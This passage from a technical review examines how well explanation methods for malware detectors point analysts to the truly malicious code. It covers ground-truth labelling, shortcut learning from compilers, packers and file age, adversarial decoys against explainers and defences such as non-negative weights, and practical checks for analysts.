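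On more than 26,000 malware samples, DeepReflect reduced the number of functions to review by 85% on average. Choosing 15% of the functions at random would give the same reduction, so this figure doesn't show that the tool kept the right ones. If the 85% reduction and 80% recall both held for the 2,000-function program, the analyst would have 300 functions to read, including 32 of the 40 malicious ones. That is a precision of about 11%, roughly five times better than chance. The calculation is only illustrative, because the 80% comes from the three labelled programs and the 85% from the much larger unlabelled set.

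Precision was higher in a small hands-on test. An analyst reviewed the 15 functions that DeepReflect highlighted in Mikey, a sample he had analysed before, and judged 13 of them malicious. One was an interesting component he had missed the first time, and the two he judged not malicious were in the bottom third of the ranking. This is encouraging, but it is one analyst's judgement of one program, with no count of the malicious functions that DeepReflect missed.

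### MalwareExpert and other analysts' notes

Labels can also come from notes that analysts have already made. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Malware Sample Analysis Based on Graph Neural Networks*, took theirs from Lumina, a service through which users of the disassembler IDA Pro share function names and comments. They assumed that analysts annotate the functions that interest them. After they removed standard library functions and functions with no connection to the rest of the program, 43 annotated functions remained in the ransomware Lockbit, 30 in Phobos and 16 in WannaCry.

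These labels mark code that interested an analyst, whether or not it is malicious. An analyst may name a harmless helper function because it makes the rest of the code easier to read, and a malicious function may have no annotation because nobody got to it.

Chen and colleagues' detector, MalwareExpert, is a GNN that classifies function call graphs. They ranked each program's calls in three ways: by deleting one call at a time, by deleting the functions at both ends of a call, and by running GNNExplainer. They then measured how far down the ranking they had to go to "cover" every annotated function. A highlighted call covers a function if an analyst could reach that function from either end of the call within a set number of steps, forwards or backwards.

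With three steps allowed, the best result was for Phobos, where the top 2% of calls (about 16 of 807) covered all 30 annotated functions. But the program has only 291 functions, and each makes and receives about 2.8 calls on average. Ignoring overlaps, three steps from a single starting point could reach 32 functions in one direction, or 64 in both directions. Sixteen randomly chosen calls might therefore also cover much of the program. Without a comparison with random calls, the 2% result is weak evidence that the ranking led to the annotated code.

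For WannaCry, GNNExplainer needed 90% of the calls. Chen and colleagues had trained the detector without ransomware, and they suspected that it recognised WannaCry by behaviour common to many kinds of malware, such as setting itself to run again after a reboot. They added 200 ransomware samples and retrained the detector. Its accuracy stayed about the same, but GNNExplainer now needed only 15% of the calls in WannaCry.

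If their reading is correct, two detectors with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how useful their explanations are, because only one relies on the behaviour an analyst is looking for. But the evidence comes from one program and one retraining, and results for Phobos and Lockbit barely changed. The measure also requires every annotated function to be covered, so a single hard-to-reach function could account for most of the 90%.

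Chen and colleagues also compared highlighted code with experts' written reports on several samples. In Phobos, GNNExplainer highlighted functions that list files and encrypt data, as ransomware must. In AZORult, which steals information, it highlighted functions that collect data from Internet Explorer, and code two steps away stole browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. In a sample from the Equation group, it highlighted functions that install a further component. These matches suggest that the explanations pointed towards relevant code, but measuring their precision would require counting the highlighted functions unrelated to the reported behaviour.

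### When the labels are also inputs

Baral and colleagues, who criticise CFGExplainer's developers for testing only faithfulness, use human labels in their own test. They examined about 50 samples from each malware family, looked for recurring malicious patterns and turned these into scoring rules. They define a behaviour as a path of blocks that ends in a sensitive system call. The rules give each behaviour a threat score from 0 to 1, and behaviours above a threshold count as malicious.

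The researchers then ranked behaviours by their contribution to the model's classification and measured coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|B_{GT} \cap B_{TopK}|}{|B_{GT}|}$$

$B_{GT}$ is the set of behaviours labelled malicious, and $B_{TopK}$ is the set of the $K$ highest-ranked behaviours. Coverage averaged 0.92 on ten samples from nine families and ranged from 0.80 to 1.00.

This result is partly circular, because the model received the threat scores as inputs. Each block's score is part of its feature list, and the model also uses scores to enlarge the features of high-threat code. To summarise a program, it then takes a weighted average of the behaviours, with weights

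$$w_t = \frac{S_t}{\sum_j S_j}$$

where $S_t$ is the threat score of behaviour $t$. If a program has two behaviours with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first has nine times the weight of the second in the average, whatever the network has learned about either. A ranking by contribution will tend to agree with the human scores because the scores helped to produce it. The researchers could remove most of this circularity by training the model without threat scores and measuring coverage against the same labels.

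Coverage is also just another name for recall, so a long enough list always scores 1. A method can have high recall even when most of the code it lists is harmless. Ipek and Sen (2025) give an example in *Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention*. An earlier method, MKLDroid, listed the ten most suspicious classes (units of code) in each Android app. Its recall was 94%, but its precision was only 14%, so about nine out of ten listed classes were harmless.

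The top ten behaviours that Baral and colleagues list for a sample of the Mydoom worm raise a similar doubt. They include paths to `send` and `WriteFile`, which fit a worm that copies itself and spreads by email. But they also include paths to `htons`, which puts a number into the byte order that networks use, and `closesocket`, which closes a connection, and ordinary network programs call both. Baral and colleagues warn that a sensitive call may belong to harmless configuration or error handling, so an analyst would have to read the paths before judging them malicious.

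### Evidence from Android apps and Python packages

Researchers have produced more labelled data for Android and Python, where the code is easier to read. Android bytecode keeps the names of the system functions it calls, and Python malware often comes as source code, so results on these programs show what is possible with more information than a typical Windows CFG detector gets.

Ipek and Sen represent each Android app as a graph of its sensitive API calls and train two attention-based GNNs on these graphs. To score a method (a function within a class), they add up the attention weights of its API calls and divide by the total for the app. They flag the method only if its score passes a threshold in both networks.

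For ground truth, Ipek and Sen read the code of 105 real malicious apps, 15 from each of seven malware variants. They checked the code against known libraries to try to avoid labeling legitimate third-party libraries as malicious. They also used 874 synthetic apps from the Mystique collection. The published Mystique labels marked some outer classes as malicious but not the inner classes that contained the harmful code, so Ipek and Sen corrected them and added labels for individual methods.

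Average precision was 90.8% and average recall 97.2%, much better than in the worked calculation, but the task was easier. Together with the reported accuracy of 97.3%, these figures imply that roughly a fifth of the methods were malicious, compared with 2% in the calculation. Selecting methods at random would therefore give a precision of about 20%, so Ipek and Sen's technique did about four times better than chance. They also chose the threshold by comparing results at several settings, so performance on new apps may be somewhat lower.

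Most of the methods the system missed contained few API calls, which kept their total attention low, but they called flagged methods or were called by them, so an analyst who followed the calls would find them. In one spyware variant, however, the system missed methods that read the phone number and redirected web addresses. No other method called these directly, so following calls from the highlighted code would not lead an analyst to them. Ipek and Sen suspect that code downloaded later triggers them.

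*LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each function in a Python package by its Fidelity+, which is how much deleting the function from the graph lowers the predicted probability that the package is malicious. A large language model then reads the highest-scoring functions and the code connected to them and identifies the malicious behaviour.

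Four of the researchers used published security advisories to help label the functions behind the main malicious behaviour in 300 packages, and settled disagreements by discussion. Their system identified the malicious functions in 287 packages, or 95.7%. This per-package success rate doesn't fall when the system also flags harmless functions. Much of the success may also come from the language model, since it reads the source code. Testing the graph scores alone would show how much they contribute.

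In the detailed example, a package posing as an encryption library has only three functions. Deleting `ciphersd`, which sends the user's name and other data to the attacker's server, lowers the predicted probability that the package is malicious from 0.73 to 0.45. Deleting either of the other two lowers it by about 0.01. The ranking clearly puts the right function first, though a random choice would do so one time in three. The fall of 0.28 is below the published selection threshold of 0.45, so the software may rescale the scores before applying the threshold.

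One of the low-scoring functions decodes the server's address, as region A does in the example program. Gao and colleagues describe the two helpers as benign in isolation but necessary for the theft. Under a broader labelling rule that counted the helpers as malicious, the explanation would have highlighted one of the three malicious functions.

They also ran the system on more than 20,000 new packages over four months and reported 32 to PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. PyPI's security team confirmed that 19 were malicious and removed them. The other 13 sent data over the network in ways also found in legitimate software.

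### Reading CFGExplainer's highlighted code again

Herath and colleagues read the top 20% of blocks in their malware samples, looking for unusual instruction patterns. Several of the patterns they list have ordinary explanations.

One pattern is an instruction that uses the EAX register immediately after a function call. On 32-bit Windows, functions normally return their results in EAX, so Herath and colleagues reasoned that the malware may be manipulating the result. In a sample of the Bifrose family, they found a call to `Sleep`, which pauses the program, followed by an instruction that loads a new value into EAX, and they classified this as code manipulation. But according to Microsoft's documentation, `Sleep` returns no value, so there was no result to manipulate, and a compiler is free to reuse EAX immediately after the call.

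The table lists this example and others. The last column gives an alternative reading for each, which an analyst would have to check in the full program.

| Family | Highlighted instructions | Published reading | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bifrose | Call `Sleep`, then load a process handle into EAX | Manipulated return value | `Sleep` returns nothing |
| Swizzor | Call `SEH_prolog`, then load a stored value into EAX | Manipulated return value | The compiler added the call to set up error handling |
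| Zlob | Call `wsprintfA`, then load a module handle into EAX | Manipulated return value | The program doesn't need the character count that `wsprintfA` returns |
| Swizzor | XOR a register with `FFFFFFFF` | Obfuscation | This flips every bit, a common step in checksums |
| Bagle | Six `nop` instructions, which do nothing | Obfuscation | Compilers use `nop` to align code in memory |

Herath and colleagues acknowledge that `nop` also appears in benign programs. Other examples are more suspicious. In a Vundo sample, the highlighted code swaps a register with itself and copies two others onto themselves, which compilers rarely have reason to do. In an Lmir sample, the program XORs a byte with an entry from a table, as a decoder might. To confirm that it is a decoder, an analyst would look for a loop around the instruction and check what the decoded bytes contain.

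The Bifrose example contains a useful lead. The value loaded into EAX is labelled `hProcess`, the name of a field that Windows fills in when a program starts another process. The analyst should find out which process this is and what the program does with it next.

For Ldpinch, Herath and colleagues worked from API calls instead. They describe a program that starts a new process and creates a pipe, a channel for passing data between processes. One thread reads from the pipe and sends the data over the network, while another receives data and writes it to the pipe. This reading is much stronger because the calls form a coherent sequence, and an attacker could use such a program to control a computer remotely. But it is still a hypothesis, and it relies on function names the detector never received. The researchers also knew that Ldpinch steals passwords, which may have influenced what they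 saw in the code.

A simple control would make readings like these more convincing. The data included benign programs, so the researchers could have counted how often each pattern appears in the highlighted blocks, in the other 80% of the same programs, and in benign files. If a call followed by a change to EAX is equally common in all three, it isn't evidence that the code is malicious. They could also have mixed highlighted blocks with randomly chosen ones and asked an analyst to judge them without telling the analyst which were which.

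### How an analyst can check highlighted code

An analyst with a single unknown file has no ground truth to compare with, but can still test whether the highlighted code does harm. These steps start with the quickest checks.

1. Identify library code. IDA Pro and Ghidra can both recognise many standard functions by comparing them with stored signatures. If region C matches a compiler's startup code, the analyst can stop looking for the theft there, although the highlight may still reveal a shortcut in the detector. A match shows where code came from, not what the program uses it for. Ransomware may encrypt files with a perfectly ordinary encryption library, so the analyst should still look at what calls a highlighted library function.

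2. Trace the callers and the data. For B2, the analyst would find the buffer that the program passes to `send`, then work backwards to the code that filled it. If that code reads the browser's password store, B2 is much more suspicious than the call to `send` alone would suggest. Tracing the destination address in the same way leads to the loop in region A, even if the explainer gave that loop a low score.

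3. Test whether the code can run. Baral and colleagues note that static features may come from code that never executes. The analyst should look for a route from one of the program's entry points to the highlighted block. If there is none, the code may be dead, but the disassembler may also have missed an indirect call, or another component may start the code later, as Ipek and Sen suspected in their spyware samples. It is safer to record "no route found" than "unreachable".

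4. Confirm the behaviour in a debugger or sandbox. On an isolated machine, the analyst can pause the program at B2 and inspect the data and the destination. The setup matters here. B1 goes to B2 only if the connection succeeds, so in a sandbox without a network the program would skip the theft and look harmless. A simulated server solves this. The analyst can also force the program into B2 with the debugger, which shows what the code does but not whether it would run on a victim's computer.

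5. Look for the same code in benign software. Code that appears in many harmless programs is unlikely to be malicious by itself. Code that appears in none of them may simply be unusual. Downing and colleagues tested this idea by loading 1,065,331 benign functions into FunctionSimSearch, a similarity tool from Google's Project Zero, and treating functions with no close match as suspicious. It performed poorly at finding the malicious functions, perhaps partly because different tools had drawn the function boundaries differently. A match is more useful. If the loop in region A also appears in fifty ordinary programs that use it to decode their settings, the case against this program has to rest on the address that the loop decodes and on what B2 sends there.

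## When the highlighted code is an artefact or a decoy

An explanation can pass every faithfulness test and still lead the analyst to harmless code. The highlighted code may be an artefact of how somebody built or collected the training files, which the detector learned to use as a shortcut. Or it may be a decoy, if the malware's author changed the program so that the detector responds to something else. One explanation usually can't show which it is. A shortcut should affect many other files, whereas a decoy may appear in only one.

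### How shortcuts get into the training data

Compilers leave traces throughout the code they produce. *Revisiting Lightweight Compiler Provenance Recovery on ARM Binaries* (2023) presents a simple model that distinguishes gcc from Clang with 99.9% accuracy, probably in part by the registers each uses for function arguments and return values. A detector can learn such traces as shortcuts, as it can the startup code in region C, but the traces can occur in any block, including B2, which sends the stolen passwords. An explainer might then highlight B2 because of its registers, and the analyst would think that the detector had recognised the theft.

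A detector can also learn shortcuts from benign files. Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili warn in *MAL2GCN* (2022) that a detector whose benign examples all come from a fresh Windows installation may just look for the word "Microsoft". Download sites offer more variety, but most of their files are installers, and many developers use the same installer software. A detector can learn to recognise the installer and ignore the program inside, so Kargarnovin and colleagues extracted the programs first. Similarly, if only the malicious training files are packed, a detector can learn to treat packing as a sign of malware. But legitimate developers also pack their software to protect intellectual property and prevent licence abuse, as Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues pointed out in *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (2020).

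The age of the files can matter just as much. In *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022) trained the Android detector Drebin on apps from different years. Drebin gives each feature, such as a permission or system call, a weight and adds up the weights of the features an app contains.

| Malware from | Benign apps from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 92.4% |
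| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 92.6% |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 95.4% |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 99.1% |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 99.3% |

Accuracy was highest when the two classes came from different periods. To find out why, Liu and colleagues explained every test prediction and counted how often each feature $j$ was among the $T$ most important:

$$\text{Count}(j, T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\,j \in \text{top}_T(i)\,\right]$$

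The bracket is 1 if feature $j$ is in the top $T$ for app $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of apps. Liu and colleagues did the same calculation for whole groups of features. When the malware was old and the benign apps were new, 90% of the benign apps had a top-ten feature that Android introduced during the period studied, compared with 18% of the malware. Drebin was largely telling old apps from new ones. When they tested this detector on new malware and old benign apps, its accuracy fell from 99% to 14%, far worse than guessing.

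One of the important features was `getDeviceId`, a call that reads a phone's identification number. Its average importance for malware was 0.44 when the malware was old and −0.03 when it was new, because Android discouraged the call from 2017 onwards. The call's high weight in old samples therefore came largely from their age, although an analyst who saw it highlighted would naturally suspect spying and might be right about that sample.

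### Measuring shortcuts in Windows detectors

Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, measured how much two Windows detectors relied on parts of a file that shouldn't matter. The detectors, MalConv and BBDNN, read raw bytes instead of a graph. Perasso and colleagues ran integrated gradients on 210 malicious and 210 benign files and grouped the scores by location:

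- the DOS header, which Windows files keep only for compatibility with older systems
- slack bytes, the unused space that a compiler leaves between sections of a file
- the overlay, which is data appended after the last section
- the compiled code.

For each region $R$, they calculated its average share of the squared scores:

$$r_R = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \frac{\lVert IG_R(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert IG(x)\rVert^2}$$

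$X$ is the set of files, $IG(x)$ contains the scores of all the bytes in file $x$, and $IG_R(x)$ contains only those in region $R$. The final score is $r_{\text{code}} - (r_{\text{DOS}} + r_{\text{slack}} + r_{\text{overlay}})$, which is positive if the code has a larger share than the three irrelevant regions together.

| Detector | Files | Code | Slack bytes | DOS header | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
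| MalConv | Benign | 53.9% | 25.7% | 4.9% | 0% |
| MalConv | Malicious | 51.1% | 9.1% | 7.1% | 0% |
| BBDNN | Benign | 48.0% | 40.8% | 2.3% | 0% |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 55.3% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 0% |

The published average scores are 0.29 for MalConv and 0.25 for BBDNN, so both models relied more on code than on the irrelevant regions. However, the scores differ widely between classes. For BBDNN, the rows above give about 0.41 for malicious files but only 0.05 for benign ones, where empty space counted almost as much as code.

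The benign test files all came from a Windows 11 system folder, so their heavy use of slack bytes may not be typical of other harmless software. The zeros for the overlay are also weak evidence, because MalConv reads only the first megabyte of a file and BBDNN the first 100 kilobytes. Most of the files were longer than a megabyte, so the detectors often wouldn't have received the overlay. Squaring the scores gives more weight to a few high-scoring bytes than to many low-scoring ones. It also removes the sign, so the shares don't show whether a region made a file look malicious or benign.

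A CFG detector doesn't receive headers or slack bytes, so it can't use them as shortcuts. But the score counts all compiled code as legitimate evidence, including compiler startup code, so a graph detector that relied entirely on region C of the example program would get a perfect score.

### Removing one shortcut can expose another

An obvious remedy is to balance the training data. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, tested this on Windows files by raising the packed share of the benign training files from 0% to 100% in six steps. Each training set had 4,396 packed malicious files and about as many benign files. They trained five detectors on each set and used TRUSTEE, a tool that approximates a model with a small decision tree, to find the most important features. They then looked up those features in the files' bytes.

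When none of the benign files were packed, the top feature in four of the five runs was the text `QQSV`, which appeared in 69% of the benign files and about 8% of the malicious ones. These letters are the machine code for four `push` instructions that Microsoft's compiler commonly generates, and packing hides them. This shortcut is in the code itself, so a CFG detector could learn something similar.

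As Mohammed and Zhang added packed benign files, the detectors switched to relying on fragments of digital certificates, which were more common in benign files. Certificates remained the main signal even when every file was packed. Overall, 85–90% of the important features were unrelated to malicious behaviour. A CFG doesn't include certificates, but a graph detector could switch in the same way, for instance from relying on a packer's code to relying on a compiler's.

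Mohammed and Zhang report the same pattern with a second type of model, XGBoost. The evidence is weaker for the first mix, where the published top features and their importance values are identical for both models in all five runs, to three decimal places. Two different models are very unlikely to produce identical figures, so one set may be a copying error. In the other mixes, the values differ between the models and the top features still relate to certificates. The results also depend on how well each decision tree matches its detector.

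*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) found a similar sequence in detectors of network attacks. The explanation tool TRUSTEE showed that the models relied on a packet's time-to-live value, a setting unrelated to the attack. After the researchers removed it and retrained the models, they relied on another irrelevant setting. The explanations showed no obvious shortcut only after a further round, so one round of explanation and retraining may not be enough.

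### Whether explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects

In all these studies the researchers had some idea of what to look for, but an analyst with an unfamiliar detector may not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this harder case on medical images and pictures of dogs. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images. They counted a model as relying on the mark if adding the mark to images from other classes made it classify more than 85% of them as the marked class. Models that did so for below 10% of the images served as clean controls.

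The researchers then compared explanations from the two groups. When they knew the mark and it was easy to see, methods such as integrated gradients and guided backpropagation could detect the shortcut. The methods were less effective for blur. When the images being explained didn't contain the mark, the explanations couldn't conclusively separate the two groups. The explanations also gave false alarms by highlighting the mark for models that didn't depend on it.

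Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether a model was fit to use, and told only some of them about possible shortcuts. None of the explanation methods helped the uninformed group detect a shortcut. In the informed group, only a method that tests for named concepts helped, and only when the shortcut was a visible mark.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by replacing the person with a classifier. They trained 100 image models with a planted shortcut and 100 without, then trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their explanations. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from models it hadn't seen, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For heatmaps, which rate each part of an image, the score was 0.80 when the shortcut was a small square, 0.83 for a stripe and 0.72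 for random noise. It fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 on images that neither contained the shortcut nor belonged to the class associated with it.

The two studies largely agree about people, since Cardozo and colleagues also conclude that people often cannot perceive the signal. They disagree about whether the explanations contain any usable information, and the classifier's results are good evidence that they do. But the researchers trained the classifier on examples they had labelled as having the shortcut or not, so they had to know the shortcut beforehand. A security team could plant a compiler shortcut in some of its own detectors and train such a classifier. It might recognise that shortcut in other detectors, but there is little reason to expect it to recognise one based on installers.

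The later malware studies don't settle whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. Liu and colleagues created the mismatch in dates themselves, and Perasso and colleagues chose the irrelevant regions in advance. The certificates that Mohammed and Zhang found come closest to an unsuspected shortcut, because their experiment was about packing. Finding them took repeated training, byte-level reading and counts across each category of file. The explanations showed where to look, but the researchers had to work out what was there. An analyst who reads one explanation of one file is much less likely to notice such a shortcut.

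### Testing for a shortcut

The easiest test is to combine explanations from many files. The analyst can group highlighted blocks with nearly the same instructions, ignoring addresses, and count the files in which each group appears. If an explainer chose 10% of blocks at random, a block that occurs once in every file would be highlighted in about 10% of files. If it is highlighted in 80% and the files come from unrelated families, the block is probably library, compiler or packer code. Someya and colleagues counted top-ranked functions in this way and found that their detector tended to recognise packers.

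Aggregation shows that some code is suspiciously common, but not why the detector responds to it. Swapping compilers tests one explanation directly. The analyst builds a malicious program and a harmless one, each with two compilers, on an isolated machine. Suppose the detector gives these malicious scores:

| Program | Compiler used for most training malware | Other compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.95 | 0.40 |
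| Harmless | 0.75 | 0.10 |

Changing the compiler moves the score by 0.55 or 0.65, while changing the behaviour moves it by 0.20 or 0.30. This detector depends more on the compiler than on what the program does. Analysts rarely have malware source code, but they could see the problem from the harmless row alone.

A change of compiler settings can have a similar effect. In *A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications*, Abusabha, Uhm and colleagues (2025) rebuilt two malware families from leaked source code with much more inlining. This ordinary optimisation copies a function's code into the functions that call it. Across six models, average detection accuracy fell from 98% on malware collected in the wild to 77% on the rebuilt files, and accuracy at naming the family fell from 87% to 44%. The models used summary statistics of the code, not graphs. The comparison lacks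 ordinary rebuilds of the same source, so rebuilding itself may have caused some of the drop. Even so, the models clearly relied on properties that can change while the program's behaviour stays the same.

Holding out part of the data requires no source code. The analyst leaves one data source, period or malware family out of training, then tests the detector on it. *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?* (2023) trained models on one malware family at a time and tested them on 184 families. Training on some families did little to help a model detect any of the others. The test can expose a difference between collections only if each collection contains both malicious and benign files. None of the three collections that Shokouhinejad and colleagues used contains both, so even if they held out one of the malicious collections, the detector could still pass by recognising the benign one.

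The most direct test is to remove the suspected artefact or add it to files in both classes. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) describes packing both the benign and the malicious test files with the same packer. If a model associates packing with malware, it will flag the harmless files. For startup code, the analyst could replace the features of region C with those of another compiler's startup code, which produces a less unusual graph than blanking them would.

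Retraining without the artefact produces a new detector, so the analyst should test the original one first. After retraining, they should aggregate the explanations again to see what has replaced the artefact.

### When the author changes the program

Programs that do the same thing can have very different graphs. Abusabha and colleagues counted 2,070 functions in a set of common command-line tools when the compiler did almost no inlining. At a standard high optimisation level, the compiler eliminated 997 of them by copying their code into the functions that called them. If a compiler did this to region B of the example program, the password theft would become part of the startup function that calls it, and an explainer that ranks whole functions could no longer separate the two.

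A malware author can make such changes deliberately, usually to evade detection, so *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* treats resistance to manipulation as a defining requirement for security detectors. But a change can also alter the explanation without altering the verdict. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) demonstrated this with images that looked the same to a person and got the same label but had very different explanations.

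Small changes to a graph can also greatly change the explanation of a GNN's prediction without changing the prediction itself. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) reports a case in which changing two edges replaced 70% of the edges in the explanation while the prediction stayed correct. Changes designed against one type of explainer also worked on another, where changing two edges replaced half of the explanation. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) also produced largely different explanations with small changes that preserved the prediction, using an attack that requires access to the model's internals.

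These figures may not apply to malware. Researchers can usually add or delete any edge in a test graph, whereas a malware author has to keep the program working, which restricts what they can change. However, an attack on an image has to be too small to notice, while Kargarnovin and colleagues point out that a malware author faces no limit on the size, content or location of a change.

Suppose the example program's author adds a harmless region D, and the explainer highlights it. If blanking D lowers the malicious score sharply, the detector used D, and the explanation is faithful even though D is a decoy. If blanking D barely changes the score but blanking B lowers it, the author has misled the explainer but not the detector. In either case, an analyst who reads only D may dismiss a correct alarm.

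### What DeepReflect's tests found

Downing and colleagues tested whether such changes could hide malicious functions from DeepReflect, their tool for finding unusual code. They obfuscated the source code of the bot rbot in five ways, which rearranged its control flow, substituted equivalent instructions, added misleading branches, or combined these techniques. DeepReflect's results stayed mostly the same. The researchers think this is partly because the tool's features include API calls, which the obfuscation didn't alter.

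Downing and colleagues also inserted ordinary code into 12 malicious functions from their three labelled programs. None of the insertions consistently hid the functions, and code that reads and writes files sometimes made a function look more unusual. This is encouraging, but the obfuscation test used only one program, and they say they are certain that DeepReflect can be evaded. Because obfuscated code is itself unusual, an analyst would also want to compare how many harmless functions the tool highlights before and after obfuscation, and to know how many malicious ones it still finds.

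### Mal2GCN and later defences

Mal2GCN, the detector built by Kargarnovin and colleagues, has a defence in its mathematics. It classifies function call graphs, and each function's features count how often it uses particular API calls and strings. Training sets every negative weight to zero, so each layer has the form

$$h^{(l)} = \phi\left(W^{(l)}h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right), \qquad W^{(l)} \ge 0$$

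where $\phi$ is a function that never decreases as its input grows. The inputs are counts, so they can't be negative either. Raising any count can then only raise the malicious score or leave it unchanged. If an author adds harmless-looking calls to a malicious function, they can't offset the evidence already there.

This restriction lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 97.4% to 96.4%. Kargarnovin and colleagues then made 2,000 altered versions of one malicious program. The unrestricted detector caught 40% of them. Adversarial training, which adds altered malware to the training set, raised this to 75%, and non-negative weights raised it to 100%. Restricting only the final classifier lowered detection to 9%, so the restriction mattered most in the message-passing layers. Because all 2,000 files came from the same program, the 100% result is weak evidence about other malware.

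The mathematical guarantee also holds only while the functions and calls in the graph stay the same. Mal2GCN averages the functions' embeddings, and an average can fall when the number of functions changes. For example, adding a function with a value of 0 to two with values of 0.8 and 0.4 lowers the average from 0.6 to 0.4. A detector that adds up embeddings would avoid this if its message passing also added neighbours' vectors without dividing by their number. No such design protects against a malware author who hides features, and Kargarnovin and colleagues list packing, encrypted strings and API calls resolved at run time as remaining weaknesses.

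Non-negative weights don't protect the explanation either. In a detector with such weights, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives every feature a score of zero or more. Added code can't lower the detector's output, but it can get a high score and push the malicious functions down the ranking. The detector would still flag the program, but the explanation would direct the analyst to the wrong code.

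Later defences rely more on training. Zheng (2024), in *MASKDROID*, criticises existing methods for depending on prior knowledge of attacks and failing against new ones. MASKDROID, an Android detector, learns to reconstruct a whole graph from a small random portion of its nodes, such as 20%, so that it relies less on any one part. This might also make fidelity tests more reliable, because the detector would be more familiar with incomplete graphs. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) found that adversarial training substantially slowed the decline in detection as attackers altered network-traffic graphs. Adversarial training was less effective for Mal2GCN, but attackers have different options with traffic graphs. Both defences aim to keep the verdict correct, so an analyst would have to test separately whether the explanation still points to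 the malicious code.

### Signs that an explanation needs checking

None of the signs below shows that a file is harmless. A detector can classify a file correctly through a shortcut, and a decoy is itself suspicious.

| Sign | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer highlights nearly the same code in unrelated malware families | Shared library, compiler or packer code | Count how often it highlights that code in benign files |
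| The file comes from a compiler, source or year that is rare in the training data | The detector is responding to the file's origin | Run the detector on harmless files of the same origin |
| The verdict changes after somebody rebuilds or unpacks the program | The detector relies on how the program was built | Compare the highlighted code in both versions |
| The verdict stays the same after a tiny change, but the highlighted code moves | A fragile explanation, or several regions that are each sufficient | Blank each region separately and compare the scores |
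| The highlighted code looks suspicious but never runs and has no known caller | A decoy, dead code or a missing edge | Look for indirect calls, then read code the program does run |
| The highlighted code doesn't fit what the sample does in a sandbox | A shortcut, a decoy or behaviour the sandbox didn't trigger | Trace the observed behaviour back to its code |

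## Using explanations in triage and in written reports

An analyst may use an explanation to decide what to read first, whether to dismiss an alarm, or what to write in a report. A faithful explanation is enough for debugging the detector, but most of these decisions also require facts about the program, which the analyst has to establish by reading or running its code.

### What an explanation is good for at each decision

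Explanations are safest when used to decide which functions to read first, because a bad ranking mainly wastes time as long as the analyst keeps reading. A good ranking could save a lot of time. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019) cites an experiment in which participants took 39 minutes on average to answer common malware-analysis questions about decompiled snippets of under 150 lines. At that pace, moving a malicious function from 30th place to third would save more than two working days. DeepReflect reduced the number of functions to review by 85%, which suggests a similar saving. The analyst can limit the harm from a misleading ranking by alternating between highlighted functions and functions chosen another way, such as those that call `send`.

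When a harmless program triggers an alarm, the explanation can suggest which other programs might also trigger false alarms. For example, if the compiler's startup code caused the alarm, other programs built with that compiler may trigger one too. If the highlighted code is the screen-capture function of a remote-support tool, the detector may have responded to real behaviour that legitimate software shares with spyware, and adding more compilers to the training data won't fix that problem. In both cases, the analyst must first establish from the program itself that the alarm is false.

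Detector maintainers can use explanations without deciding whether any code is malicious, because they need to know what changes the score, and they can test that directly. Mohammed and Zhang warn that even minor imbalances among packed benign, unpacked benign, packed malicious and unpacked malicious files can mislead a classifier. So if explanations keep highlighting packer code, maintainers should count the training files in all four categories. They can also keep a false alarm as a test case for later versions.

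A signature is a pattern, such as a sequence of bytes, that a scanner searches for in files. Highlighted code is a reasonable place to look for one, but a signature taken from region C of the example program would match harmless software from the same compiler. The loop in region A is a better candidate if it contains an unusual decoding key. The analyst should allow addresses to vary, because they change when the linker moves the code. *AsmRAG* similarly masks absolute addresses when it compares functions, but keeps register names and constants. A signature that finds related malware and matches nothing in a large benign collection is useful even if the explanation that led to it was unfaithful.

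Similarity to known samples is better evidence of a file's family than a high importance score. A classifier normally picks from a fixed list of families, so it may assign the first sample of a new family to an old one. AsmRAG assigns a file to the family whose known functions are most similar in total to the functions it flagged. Its reported F1 score for 17 families is 0.95, although the published scores for individual families average 0.91. The smallest family, with 12 test files, scored 0.71. Many errors involved families with related code, such as Sality and Virtob. A report should therefore name the matching function and the second-best family, and leave out behaviours known from the family but not confirmed in this sample.

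### Why code outside the highlight may still be malicious

A function can have a low score because the detector didn't need it, because another function provided the same evidence, or because the explainer missed it. Even AsmRAG's function classifier, which is designed to find malicious functions, had a recall of 89.2%. If its misses were independent, then in a program with five malicious functions it would find all five only 56% of the time.

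That recall figure also depends on the labels. In a related test of AsmRAG's search, functions inherited their file's family label. Some families in the data, including Neshta and Sality, insert their code into other programs, so a file's label can be wrong for many of its functions.

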